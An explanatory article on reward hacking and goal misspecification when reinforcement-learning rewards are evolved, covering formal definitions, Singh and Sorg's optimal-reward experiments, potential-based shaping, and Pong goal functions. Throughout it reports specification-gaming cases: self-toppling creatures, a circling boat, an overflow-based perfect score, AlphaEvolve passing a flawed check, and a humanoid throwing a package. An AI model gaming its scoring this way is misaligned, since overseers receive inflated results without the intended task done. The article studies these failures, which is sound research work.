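# Reward hacking and goal misspecification when reinforcement-learning rewards are evolved

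## What an evolved reward is and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. A person usually writes the reward function, the rule that produces this signal. To evolve a reward, a computer instead tries many reward functions, trains an agent on each, scores the agents on a separate measure, and makes new variants of the reward functions that led to the best scores. This search replaces much of the manual work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 per cent called their own rewards sub-optimal. But the search selects rewards using that separate measure, and an agent can score well on it without doing what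 the designer intended.

### Agent, policy, reward and return

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a household cleaning robot as its example of an agent. At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number. The reward function determines that number, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A policy that cleans the attic and the kitchen then receives 1 + 3 = 4.

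That total is the return. In longer tasks, later rewards usually count for less, and the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. The reward is the training algorithm's only information about what the owner wants, so if the reward function gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen, nothing in training favours a policy that cleans it.

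### The two loops

Reward search wraps a second loop around this training. The inner loop trains one policy on one candidate reward. The outer loop searches over the candidates. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, give a version general enough to stand for most of the others:

1. The designer writes a goal function, a measure that turns an agent's behaviour into a score. (Other papers call it the fitness function, the task metric or the benchmark score.)
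2. The search proposes a first batch of candidate rewards, for instance at random.
3. The inner loop trains a policy on each candidate.
4. Each policy then runs for a separate test period, and the goal function scores what it does there.
5. The search drops the candidates with the worst scores.
6. It adds mutated rewards to the batch and goes back to step 3, until the candidates run out or the scores stop improving.

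When Muszyński and colleagues evolved rewards for the video game Pong, different rewards survived depending on whether the goal was to win, to lose or to keep the ball in play.

Other methods follow the same outline but differ in the details. Ma and colleagues keep only the best reward from each round and have a language model write 16 new versions of it. They run five rounds per search and five searches per task, training up to 400 policies for one task. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. These searches take so much computation because every step of the outer loop includes a full course of learning. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same inefficiency in nature, where animals learn within a lifetime while natural selection and mutation set the next generation's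 rewards.

The agent learns from the candidate reward and never receives its score on the goal function. Selection in its simplest form ranks candidate rewards only by that score, regardless of how the agent earned it, so a reward that teaches a trick ranks as high as one that teaches a sound method if both lead to the same score.

An agent can sometimes train directly on the goal function, but often that function gives too little guidance. If it registers only success or failure at the end of a long task, for example, the agent has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything. Faust and colleagues also point out that a simulated humanoid trained only on distance travelled might run with its arms flailing or roll along the ground. A denser reward helps with the lack of guidance, but it helps with the strange movement only if some criterion in the search favours walking over rolling.

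### The formal statement

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the search its standard definition. Take a learning agent, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions it could use, and a probability distribution $P$ over the environments in which it should do well. Pick a reward function $r$ and draw an environment $E$. The agent learns from $r$ in $E$, and everything that happens along the way makes up a history $h$. The goal function $F$ turns the history into one number. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected score:

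$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\,[F(h)]$$

No one can compute this expectation exactly except in very small tasks, so Singh and colleagues estimate it. They draw an environment, run a fresh agent in it for one lifetime under $r$, and record $F(h)$. They repeat this N times and take the average. The search then compares reward functions by these averages.

The 2009 definition scores a reward on the agent's whole history, including the mistakes it makes while learning, so a reward scores higher if the agent learns from it quickly. Faust and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, score the trained policy instead. A reward can then lead to any amount of bad behaviour during training without lowering its score.

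In either form, the optimal reward is defined for a particular agent, amount of training and distribution of environments, so changing any of these may change which reward is optimal. Singh and colleagues also place almost no constraint on $F$, which can be any function from histories to numbers. This generality is convenient, but the definition offers no help in choosing $F$, and the formula doesn't include what the designer actually wants.

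### Four things that can come apart

The intended task, the goal function, the evolved reward and the policy are four different things. The intended task is what the designer wants the agent to do, including requirements that nobody wrote down. The goal function is the designer's attempt to measure how well the agent does that task. The evolved reward is whatever rule the search found to raise the goal function's score, and the policy is what the agent learned from that rule.

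Goal misspecification occurs when the goal function leaves out part of the intended task or counts something it should not. The evolved reward differs from the goal function on purpose, because the search is meant to find a reward that trains the agent better than the goal function would. Singh and colleagues stress that the best such reward need not resemble the goal function. The policy can also differ from what the evolved reward favors, because learning algorithms often settle on policies that fall short of the highest possible return. A designer can therefore read the code of an evolved reward to see what the agent received credit for, but cannot be certain from it what the agent will do.

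### Two levels of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a measure without doing what the designer meant the measure to capture. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a definition about pairs of reward functions. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

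so that a change which looks like an improvement on one measure makes things worse on the other. Their paper has a proxy and a true reward in mind. With an evolved reward there are two places for such a reversal, one between the evolved reward and the goal function and one between the goal function and the intended task.

The cleaning robot can show both. Suppose the owner wants all three rooms clean, but the goal function counts only the attic and the bedroom, perhaps because only those rooms have a dirt sensor. Suppose also that each robot learns to clean exactly the rooms it is rewarded for cleaning.

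| Candidate reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Rooms cleaned | Return on its own reward | Goal score | Wanted rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | kitchen | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | attic, bedroom | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | all three | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The kitchen robot hacks its evolved reward by earning the maximum from it while scoring zero on the goal function. This is hacking at the first level. Selection routinely discards the candidate reward because its goal score is zero, and the next round starts from a different one. If the scores are reliable and the batch contains a better candidate, the designer doesn't need to know that the hack happened.

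The robot that skips the kitchen hacks the goal function, which is the second level. It gets the same perfect score as the robot that cleans the whole house, so which one is selected is down to chance. If the battery sometimes runs flat before a robot has finished three rooms, the thorough robot occasionally misses the bedroom, its average goal score falls below 2, and the search discards it in favour of the robot that never enters the kitchen. Running the search for longer does not help, because every round ranks the candidates on the same score.

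Skalse and colleagues use the same house to show that when a robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, a measure that counts attic and bedroom is unhackable with respect to one that counts all three rooms equally, since no choice of rooms is strictly better on the first and strictly worse on the second. The tie in the table remains, however, so the wrong robot can still be selected. They also prove that once policies may act at random, any two reward functions are hackable over the set of all such policies, except in the trivial cases where one of them is constant or the two rank every policy alike. The theorem concerns reward functions in a fixed environment, so it does not strictly cover every goal function one could write. It also shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that a search will find it. Still, a procedure that trains hundreds of policies and keeps the top scorer has many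 chances to find such a pair.

Faust and colleagues report a case from a real search that looks like the second level. They evolved rewards for a simulated humanoid that had to get up from the floor, using two goal functions. One was the return on the benchmark's own hand-written reward (its reference reward). With one of their two learning algorithms, the winner under that measure was the only policy that fully stood up, but their videos show it falling and standing up again in a loop. The other goal function was the height reached, and it led to a policy that rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. Whether the loop counts as a failure depends on the intended task, though most people who ask for a robot that stands up would expect it to remain standing. The problem was not visible in the score, and Faust and colleagues found it by watching the videos.

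### A short history of the methods

The idea comes from artificial life. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated organisms that inherited two neural networks. One scored the organism's situation, and the other chose actions and learned from that score during the organism's life. The organisms had only to survive, with no written goal function, and populations with both learning and evolution did better than populations with either alone. Singh and colleagues supplied the formal definition in 2009 and found their rewards by trying every point on a grid, in small worlds such as one where an agent needs water before it can eat. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes this kind of near-exhaustive search as very time-consuming. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched a far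 larger space by using genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs. In 2019, Faust and colleagues searched a narrower space, keeping the terms of a benchmark's existing reward and changing only the weights. Their method is evolution only in a loose sense, because it picks each new set of weights with a statistical model of past trials. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, they reported a 489 per cent gain over tuning the learning algorithm's own settings.

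Language models that write code changed the search again. In 2023 Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write and revise reward programs, and the evolved rewards beat rewards hand-written by experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. That figure measures success on the same goal function that was used to select the rewards, so it is evidence about the first level of hacking but tells us little about the second. Methods since then mostly refine the search. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation, using both mutation and crossover (combining parts of two candidates), and Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, evolve what the agent observes together with its reward. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) replaces a fixed search script with agentic optimisation, while *R^2E* (2026) divides reward writing among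 specialised roles. Fewer methods change what scores the candidates. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework, lists 12 that learn from feedback on trained policies. In that framework, eight of the 12 rank candidates by the benchmark score and only two by a model's judgement of the agent's behaviour.

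## Why the best reward often differs from the goal function

In both of their 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues found rewards that led to higher scores than rewards based on the goal function itself. Goal-based rewards are the obvious candidates in any reward search. If the designer scores an agent by how often it eats, for example, the reward can be 1 for each meal and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns from the same measure later used to score it. The experiments searched the candidates exhaustively, so the luck of particular mutations can't explain the result.

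### An agent that must drink before it can eat

The first experiment uses a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner holds food and another holds water, and both stay in place for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating keeps it from being hungry for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. The goal function counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty.

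Each candidate reward consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such sets. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, for every situation and action, of the discounted reward that will follow. The best of the 3,240 rewards had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
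| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step if it is also thirsty and only 0.01 if it is not. The difference, −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04, is the thirst penalty. Singh and colleagues left the bottom row out of this calculation because the agent is rarely in those states. A goal-based reward depends only on hunger, so its thirst penalty is zero. Every reward that beat the best goal-based reward had a positive thirst penalty, and the highest-scoring reward had a penalty of 0.04.

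The penalty helps because drinking then improves the agent's reward immediately. Under a goal-based reward, drinking brings no reward until the agent has walked to the food and eaten, and Q-learning has to pass the credit for the meal back along the whole route. With unlimited time, it would do this and find the best policy, but the score adds up over the agent's lifetime, and an agent eats little while it is still learning where to drink. The reward encodes what is true in every lifetime, that water makes eating possible, and each agent learns where the food and water are.

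The penalty also has to stay small. With the best reward, an agent that stands at the water and drinks whenever thirst returns still loses about 0.01 at most steps, so it can do better by going to eat. If being hungry but not thirsty brought 0.8 instead, the same agent would average more than 0.7 per step without moving, while a meal would usually bring 0.5, so training would not favour leaving. Singh and colleagues' candidates included rewards of this sort. Agents trained with them were free of thirst far more of the time than agents trained with the best reward, but ate too seldom to score well. This is first-level reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the evolved reward, and the goal score reveals it.

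The negative numbers in the top row also help by making the agent keep trying new actions. Q-learning begins here with all its estimates close to zero, so if an ordinary step brings slightly less than zero, the actions the agent has tried look worse than the ones it has not. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simplest goal-based reward, which gives exactly 0 for every hungry step, did very poorly because it lacks this effect.

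The bottom row gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, but the agent has no way to aim for the higher reward. It cannot eat while thirsty, and whether thirst returns just after a meal is random. A reader who didn't know these rules could easily think the reward teaches the agent to go thirsty.

### Opening empty boxes

The second experiment uses the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. A closed box normally holds food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step and then the food escapes, so the agent has to eat at once. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The goal function counts meals, and the 54,000 candidate rewards depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes.

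In one version of Singh and colleagues' experiment, agents lived for 10,000 steps and the boxes held food throughout. In another, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could score during that half, whatever its reward. The best reward for the second version gave 0.5 for having eaten if both boxes were open and 0.3 otherwise. It gave −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step and −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half-open, so opening a box reduced the penalty by 0.04 even when there was nothing inside. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that when food was present throughout, the best reward gave a positive amount, 0.1 or 0.2, for a half-open box.

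Agents with the best reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. By the time food appeared, they had learned where the boxes were and how to get between them, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best goal-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, whereas agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the two. Running is better in most layouts because a box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk is usually shorter. Here too the bonus could be too strong. Some rewards led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time without stopping to eat.

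The agent's score over its full lifetime shows that its habit of opening boxes was useful. At step 5,000, though, its score was still zero and the boxes it opened were empty, so an observer might well have called the habit reward hacking. Agents that kept opening boxes and never ate would have looked much the same at that point. How closely a reward resembles the goal function is therefore a poor guide to how good the reward is.

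### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In both experiments the agent had too little time to learn the best policy from the goal function alone. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) generalized this explanation. A learner is bounded if a limit, such as a short lifetime, shallow planning or a faulty model of its surroundings, stops it from earning the highest possible return. A reward that differs from the goal function can offset that limit and so raise the goal score.

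Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, his dissertation, compares limited and unlimited agents to show how much a designer can gain in this way. Let $S(r, \ell)$ be the expected goal score of learner $\ell$ when it learns from reward $r$. Let $r_F$ be the goal-based reward and $\ell^{*}$ a learner with no limits. If $r_F$ is in the set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$, then

$$S(r_F, \ell) \;\le\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} S(r, \ell) \;\le\; S(r_F, \ell^{*}).$$

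The first inequality holds because the search can always return the goal-based reward. The second holds because an unlimited learner that pursues the goal function directly gets the highest score any agent could. A different reward can therefore recover at most the difference between the limited and unlimited learners' scores. For an unlimited learner that difference is zero, so no reward improves on the goal function.

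Sorg tested this with an agent whose limit, its planning depth, he could adjust. A simulated bird moves through three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of its world and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some squares it has to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. The candidate rewards combined an amount for eating with a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken from its current position. Without planning, the bird moved at random, so the reward made no difference. At intermediate depths, the bonus led it to search the corridors systematically whenever the worm was out of planning range, and in some cases it ate as much as a bird that planned two steps further with the goal-based reward. The advantage disappeared at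 depths of eight steps or more.

The gain from using a different reward can be very large when the agent has a limit that longer training cannot remove. In a second version of the corridors, the bird sees the worm only when they are on the same square, and it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant. As a result, after eating at some spot, it keeps expecting food there. Singh and colleagues found that over 10,000 steps in this version, birds with the goal-based reward ate about 1 worm on average, birds that moved at random about 60, and birds with the best reward about 409. The best reward put a weight of 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating, the only thing the goal function counts. The bonus did not repair the faulty model, and in Sorg's longer runs an agent that kept proper track of where the worm could still be ate about 50% more per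 step.

If the reward compensates for a limit, a different limit calls for a different reward. Sorg shows this most clearly with an agent that can either eat worms where it finds them or carry one to a pond and use it to catch a fish. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg found the best reward separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward was large and positive for worms and large and negative for fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have had too few steps left to benefit. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward was positive for fish and negative for worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait.

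Agents given goal-based rewards switched from worms to fish only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps. The switching point also depended on how often the agent acted at random, since each random action on the way to the pond might be to eat the worm. A search that used lifetimes of 20,000 steps would therefore select a reward that trains agents to avoid the food the designer values most. That reward is the right choice for those lifetimes, but a poor one if someone later uses it to train an agent for longer.

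These results conflict with the standard advice in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which is to use the reward to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A bonus for opening boxes specifies how. Singh and colleagues (2010) accept the advice for rewards that people write by hand, because many agents have learned to collect bonuses for intermediate steps without ever reaching the final goal. They defend the rewards in their own experiments because an extensive search produced them. Such a search can rule out a bonus that distracts the agent from eating, since that bonus lowers the goal score, but it can't rule out one that distracts the agent from something the goal function leaves out.

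### Shaping rewards that keep the same best policy

A designer can add bonuses to a reward without changing which policy is best. A 1998 experiment that Sorg recounts shows why this matters. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction. They set no matching penalty for riding in the wrong direction, so the agent rode in circles, collecting the bonus on one half of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

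Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, for instance a higher number the closer the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, in addition to the original reward, the bonus

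$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Over a path of $T$ steps, most of these terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\,\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore receives the same total bonus from a given starting point, so riding in circles gains nothing and the best policy under the original reward is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

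The policy that earns the most evolved reward isn't guaranteed to be the best one by the goal function, and in Sorg's fish and worms example it sometimes isn't. Selection shows only that agents trained on the reward scored well on the goal function in the tests. A designer who wants the guarantee can restrict the search to potentials, as Elfwing and colleagues did in 2008 with genetic programming.

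The restriction also has drawbacks. The guarantee concerns the optimal policy, which a limited learner may never reach. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaping bonus has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as a different set of starting estimates. The agent gradually replaces those estimates with what it learns, so a shaping bonus for opening boxes could wear off before the food arrived. Shaping does not help the bird that cannot see the worm, because the best plan under its faulty model is a bad one, and shaping does not change which plan is best. Sorg shows in a later chapter that for some agents even the best potential-based reward does worse than a reward from outside that class.

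Shaping also preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, whatever that policy is. If the original reward is a goal function that omits part of the intended task, the omission remains after shaping. Potential-based shaping therefore guards against harmful bonuses, which are a first-level reward hacking problem, but not against second-level problems such as this omission.

### Rewards from birth and death alone

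In all these experiments a researcher defined success. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed that step in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. They simulated a population that starts with 50 agents in a flat, walled world with scattered food. Agents gain energy from food and lose it by moving and over time. At every step each agent may die, which is more likely if it is old or low on energy, or produce a child, which is more likely if it has more energy. Nothing ranks the agents, and a reward spreads only if its carriers have more surviving descendants.

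The reward has two evolving weights, one for food eaten and one for the strength of the agent's movements. A child inherits its parent's weights with random changes, but it starts with a random policy and has to learn from its reward during its lifetime. The weights began near zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

As Kanagawa and Doya expected, the reward's weight on food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. They also expected a negative weight on movement, because movement uses energy. Three runs ended with a slightly negative weight, but the other two ended with a large positive one, so those agents were rewarded simply for moving vigorously. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this gets newborns to explore before they have found any food, though it can make experienced agents waste energy.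 Their guess resembles Sorg's account of rewards that offset a learner's limits, the limit here being inexperience, but they did not test it separately.

How far the weights moved depended on how hard it was to survive. When food was dense or concentrated in the middle of the world, agents survived easily and the weights hardly evolved. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Other agents also matter because they compete for the same food. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out that when agents evolve together, each agent's behaviour changes what helps the others survive, so there is no fixed reward for evolution to converge on.

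The strangest weights appeared when Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food with a separate reward weight. Poor food gave a fifth of the energy of normal food, and its weight ranged from mainly negative to positive. Poisonous food took energy away, and agents could tell it apart from normal food by sight, but its weight was positive in most runs, so these agents were rewarded for eating something that harmed them. Their weights for normal food were larger, and they presumably ate enough of it to reproduce despite the poison.

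## Writing the goal function: how a high score can miss the intended task

Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved without a written goal function, but an engineer who wants a robot to walk or deliver a package has to write one. Anything the engineer leaves out of the function doesn't affect which rewards survive. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on the goal function without accomplishing the intended task. A reward that teaches an exploit survives whenever the exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour.

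### Why selection keeps exploits

Write $F(\pi)$ for the goal score of a trained policy $\pi$. Let $\pi_{\text{int}}$ be the highest-scoring policy that does the intended task and that some candidate reward can teach, and let $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ be an exploit. Suppose that

$$F(\pi_{\text{exp}}) > F(\pi_{\text{int}})$$

and that at least one candidate reward leads an agent to the exploit. That candidate then outranks every candidate that teaches the intended task. If the search keeps only the top scorer, the next batch consists of variations on the reward that taught the exploit.

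A longer search is more likely to include a candidate that teaches the exploit. If each candidate independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that a search of $n$ candidates includes at least one is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 33 per cent for 40 candidates and 98 per cent for 400. In practice, candidates are not independent. Each batch descends from earlier winners, so an exploit that has scored well once tends to spread. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this risk for evolved algorithms, where one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its exploit to the whole population.

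A goal function that scores a delivery robot by speed leaves out careful handling, but this does no harm as long as the robot has no faster method than carrying the package. The omission starts to matter once the robot can throw the package. A goal function can therefore leave out some requirements, as long as it ranks the intended behaviour above every exploit that the search can reach. This is difficult because the designer rarely knows what those exploits are.

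### Loopholes in evolutionary computation

Researchers in evolutionary computation knew about this problem long before language models began to write rewards. They usually evolve designs, programs or controllers directly and select among them with a goal function, also called a fitness function. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, says reward hacking is familiar to most people in the field. In one example, an office-cleaning robot earns fitness for each mess it cleans up, so it makes new messes to clean.

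Lehman distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, in which the robot reaches its goal but breaks a vase on the way because the fitness function has no penalty for breakage. In a reward search, both happen because the goal function omits something the owner wants. If it omits keeping the vase intact, the search will keep a reward that trains the robot to go through the vase when that route is quicker.

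*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results, many of them exploits. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them on their average speed along the ground over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole is often simpler to evolve than the intended behaviour. Sims's creatures could score well by growing tall and falling over, without evolving the joint coordination needed for a working gait.

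Sims removed the exploit by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Such fixes don't always work. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into static towers, which scored well without moving. He then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a tower can't raise by standing still. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump almost ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a long, thin pole with a heavy head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot, which was the block being measured, high into the air.

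Often the missing requirement is one no expert would think to write down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In another project, physicists supplied an energy model for carbon atoms and asked for low-energy structures. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, and the next result violated a different physical law.

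A high score can also miss the intended task when the goal function is sound but the test has a flaw. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were edible. The experiment happened to alternate strictly between food and poison, so networks with almost no connections scored well by reversing whatever had just happened, without using most of their sensory input. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and scored it partly on mechanical stress. Some solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and became zero, which earned a perfect score.

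Current systems have the same problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model mutates computer programs, produced what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls a "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, the scoring program had to confirm that a condition such as positivity held everywhere, but it checked only a discrete version, so a false solution could pass. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, one user reported that the system had created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it.

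These cases can't show how often exploits occur, because people collected them for being striking. The published record may also understate how common they are because, as Lehman points out, experimenters usually find an exploit while setting up an experiment, change the fitness function, and publish only the version that worked.

### How a denser reward can lead to an exploit

Sometimes a flawed goal function does no harm because the task is too hard for the agent to learn. For example, a goal function that gives 1 if a package reaches its target and 0 otherwise doesn't distinguish between pushing the package and throwing it. But an agent that trains directly on such a sparse signal will seldom learn to do either.

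Reward search is meant to remove that obstacle. Some candidate rewards will give the agent credit for approaching the package, touching it and moving it towards the target, and the search keeps whichever most improves the success rate. If throwing is the easier way to succeed, the surviving reward may give credit for each step towards a good throw. A better search can therefore help the agent learn an exploit that it would not have learned from the goal function alone.

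Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report a case that fits this account in *RDA*. In one task from HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks, the instruction was to deliver a package by walking up to it, standing behind it, and pushing it gently to the target while staying in contact. They compared their own method, RDA, with Eureka, the language-model search by Ma and colleagues. The humanoid trained with Eureka's evolved reward threw the package. Hand-written rewards, including one that only signaled success, largely failed on the four HumanoidBench tasks.

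Eureka and RDA worked from the same instruction, which described gentle pushing. In Eureka, the instruction could influence which rewards the model proposed, but not the score that ranked them. RDA includes the instruction in the score by having a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, watch each policy and rate how well it follows each part of the instruction. On HumanoidBench the two methods had similar success rates, but RDA's policies followed the instructions better. Another model, GPT-4.1, gave the ratings for this comparison, so the size of the difference depends on that model's judgement. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks both methods followed the instructions well, perhaps because a robot arm that picks up or inserts an object has fewer ways to succeed improperly.

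The designer can also unintentionally steer the search towards exploits. *MLREF* (2026), another language-model method, prompts its model, before it writes any reward code, not to assume that the behaviour has to be "smooth, stable, or human-like", and adds that success may come from aggressive or surprising interactions. If the goal function is complete, this advice helps by keeping the model from ruling out good solutions too early. But if the goal function omits gentle handling, the same advice widens the search towards rough handling.

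A dense reward can also create its own exploit, as the bonus for the circling bicycle did. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course in the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. A reward search would discard this reward if it scored boats on finishing time, but might well select it if it scored them on blocks hit.

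### Winning, losing and cooperating in Pong

The Pong experiment by Muszyński and colleagues is small enough that a reader can check the goal functions by hand. The agent controls the right-hand paddle. The reward depends only on which of three regions the ball is in: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or behind the agent's paddle. Each region gives a reward of either 0 or 1 per step, which makes eight possible signals. The signal 100 gives a reward of 1 when the agent has just scored, 010 while the ball is in play, and 001 when the agent has just conceded a point.

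Muszyński and colleagues scored winning by the number of points the agent won, losing by the number it lost, and cooperation by the average time until either side scored. The search began with three of the signals and added the other five along the way, with a test of 100,000 steps after every further million steps of training. By 8 million steps one signal remained for each goal: 100 for winning, 000 for losing and 110 for cooperation. Muszyński and colleagues also trained agents on all eight signals without eliminating any, with these results at 8 million steps:

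| Signal | Pays when | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | 0 | 1,382 | 72.27 |
| 001 | agent concedes | 0 | 1,375 | 72.62 |
| 010 | ball is in play | 48 | 503 | 180.99 |
| 011 | ball is in play or agent concedes | 2 | 1,381 | 72.23 |
| 100 | agent scores | 494 | 499 | 100.44 |
| 101 | either side scores | 0 | 1,380 | 72.40 |
| 110 | agent scores or ball is in play | 194 | 200 | 253.17 |
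| 111 | always | 0 or 1 | 1,370 | 72.94 |
| Random play | | 58 | 999 | 94.49 |

The number of points won under 111 can be calculated from the other two columns. At 72.94 steps per point, 100,000 steps makes about 1,371 points. The agent lost 1,370 of these, so it won about one.

The winning signal for the goal of losing at Pong never gives a reward, so its agent had nothing to learn from, yet it lost 1,382 points, seven more than the agent that was rewarded for conceding. The signal 111 gives the same reward at every step, which is equally uninformative, and its agent lost 1,370. Both agents did worse at Pong than random play, presumably because a network that has learned nothing useful keeps choosing much the same move, while random movement sometimes puts the paddle in the ball's path. An agent trained on a separate baseline signal, which gave a reward only at the moment of conceding, lost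 1,392 points, so on this goal function an agent that had learned to lose scored less than 1 per cent higher than one that had learned nothing.

Whether 000 is a failure depends on why someone wants an agent that loses. If only lost points matter, an agent that cannot play is a good solution. A designer who wants a practice partner that keeps up a rally and then lets a beginner win would need a different goal function, because this one does not reward the rally.

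The cooperation score is the length of the test divided by the total number of points both sides scored, apart from rounding and a few steps at the edges. With 110, the agent won 194 points and lost 200, and 100,000 / 394 is about 254, close to the 253.17 in the table. Anything that makes points rarer raises this score. An agent can do that by sending back easy balls, as a cooperative partner would, but it can also do it by defending well while trying to win every rally.

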